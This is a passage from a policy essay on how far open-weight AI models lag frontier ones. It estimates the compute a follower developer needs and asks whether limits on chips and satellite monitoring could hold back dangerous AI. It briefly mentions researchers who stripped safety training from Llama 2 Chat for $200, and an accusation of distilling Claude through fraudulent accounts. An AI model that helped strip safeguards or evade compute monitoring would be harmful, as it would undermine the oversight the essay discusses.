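Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, so private benchmarks are probably a better guide to general ability. Three months is therefore probably an underestimate.

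People who think AI resembles software consider even a ten-month lag between frontier models and similar downloadable ones short. A government could spend years negotiating a limit on frontier models, and anyone with enough chips could download a similar model before the first inspection. The lag has also remained a matter of months while the compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year.

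Supporters of chip controls can point out that wealthy companies trained these models and then chose to publish them. Amazon owns some of the world's largest AI campuses. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models, so the true gap may be larger. Some followers may also depend on the leaders' models. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude.

A simple calculation suggests how much compute a follower needs. Suppose the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year and training efficiency improves by a factor of g. To match what the leader had L years ago, a follower with the same methods needs a fraction of the leader's current compute equal to

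f = (5 × g)<sup>−L</sup>.

| Time behind the leader | Share of compute needed at 3-fold a year | Share of compute needed at 10-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 51 percent | 38 percent |
| 6 months | 26 percent | 14 percent |
| 1 year | 7 percent | 2 percent |
| 2 years | 0.4 percent | 0.04 percent |

A company three months behind would therefore still need more than a third of the leader's compute. If Moonshot trained Kimi with much less, it must have used better methods than its rivals or trained it on their models' answers. The short lag is good evidence that frontier capabilities spread quickly, but not that developing them from scratch now takes little compute.

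If the leader uses 100,000 chips, a follower staying two years behind would need only about 440 at threefold a year, or 40 at tenfold. A small company could afford either number, and satellites would be very unlikely to identify the site.

### Reaching, following and running

For now, developing frontier AI is more like enriching uranium than writing ordinary software. Leading developers use efficiency gains to train more capable models rather than to build smaller data centers, so a new competitor still needs large numbers of chips and the electricity to run them. Governments could limit this compute, although a given amount does not correspond to a known level of danger.

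AI development may not always depend so heavily on compute. Epoch AI noted a recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data and methods accounted for more of the progress. Barnett also considers a possible new approach to AI that would need far less compute. Its discovery could make limits on chips obsolete almost at once.

Catching up with the leading AI developers resembles enrichment at first, but becomes more like ordinary software the longer a follower is willing to wait. If governments stopped the leaders from training larger models, other developers would gradually need less compute to catch up. A training run that needs a gigawatt today would need only 10 megawatts after about two years if the requirement fell tenfold a year, or after a little over four years if it fell threefold a year. Satellite images become unreliable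 for finding data centers at around that size. Limits on chips might therefore delay determined followers by two to four years, or longer if the limits also slowed research. That could be enough time to prepare for a dangerous capability, but it would not permanently prevent the capability from spreading.

Running a finished model is much like running ordinary software. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, and a few chips can run these models. Changing a model can also be cheap. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

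Limits on chips could still restrict how widely people use an existing model, but governments could not reliably eliminate it. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and Barnett writes that nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Barnett's proposed system would therefore let people keep running existing models but try to stop developers from training dangerous ones. If that failed, governments would have to monitor even clusters of a few chips.
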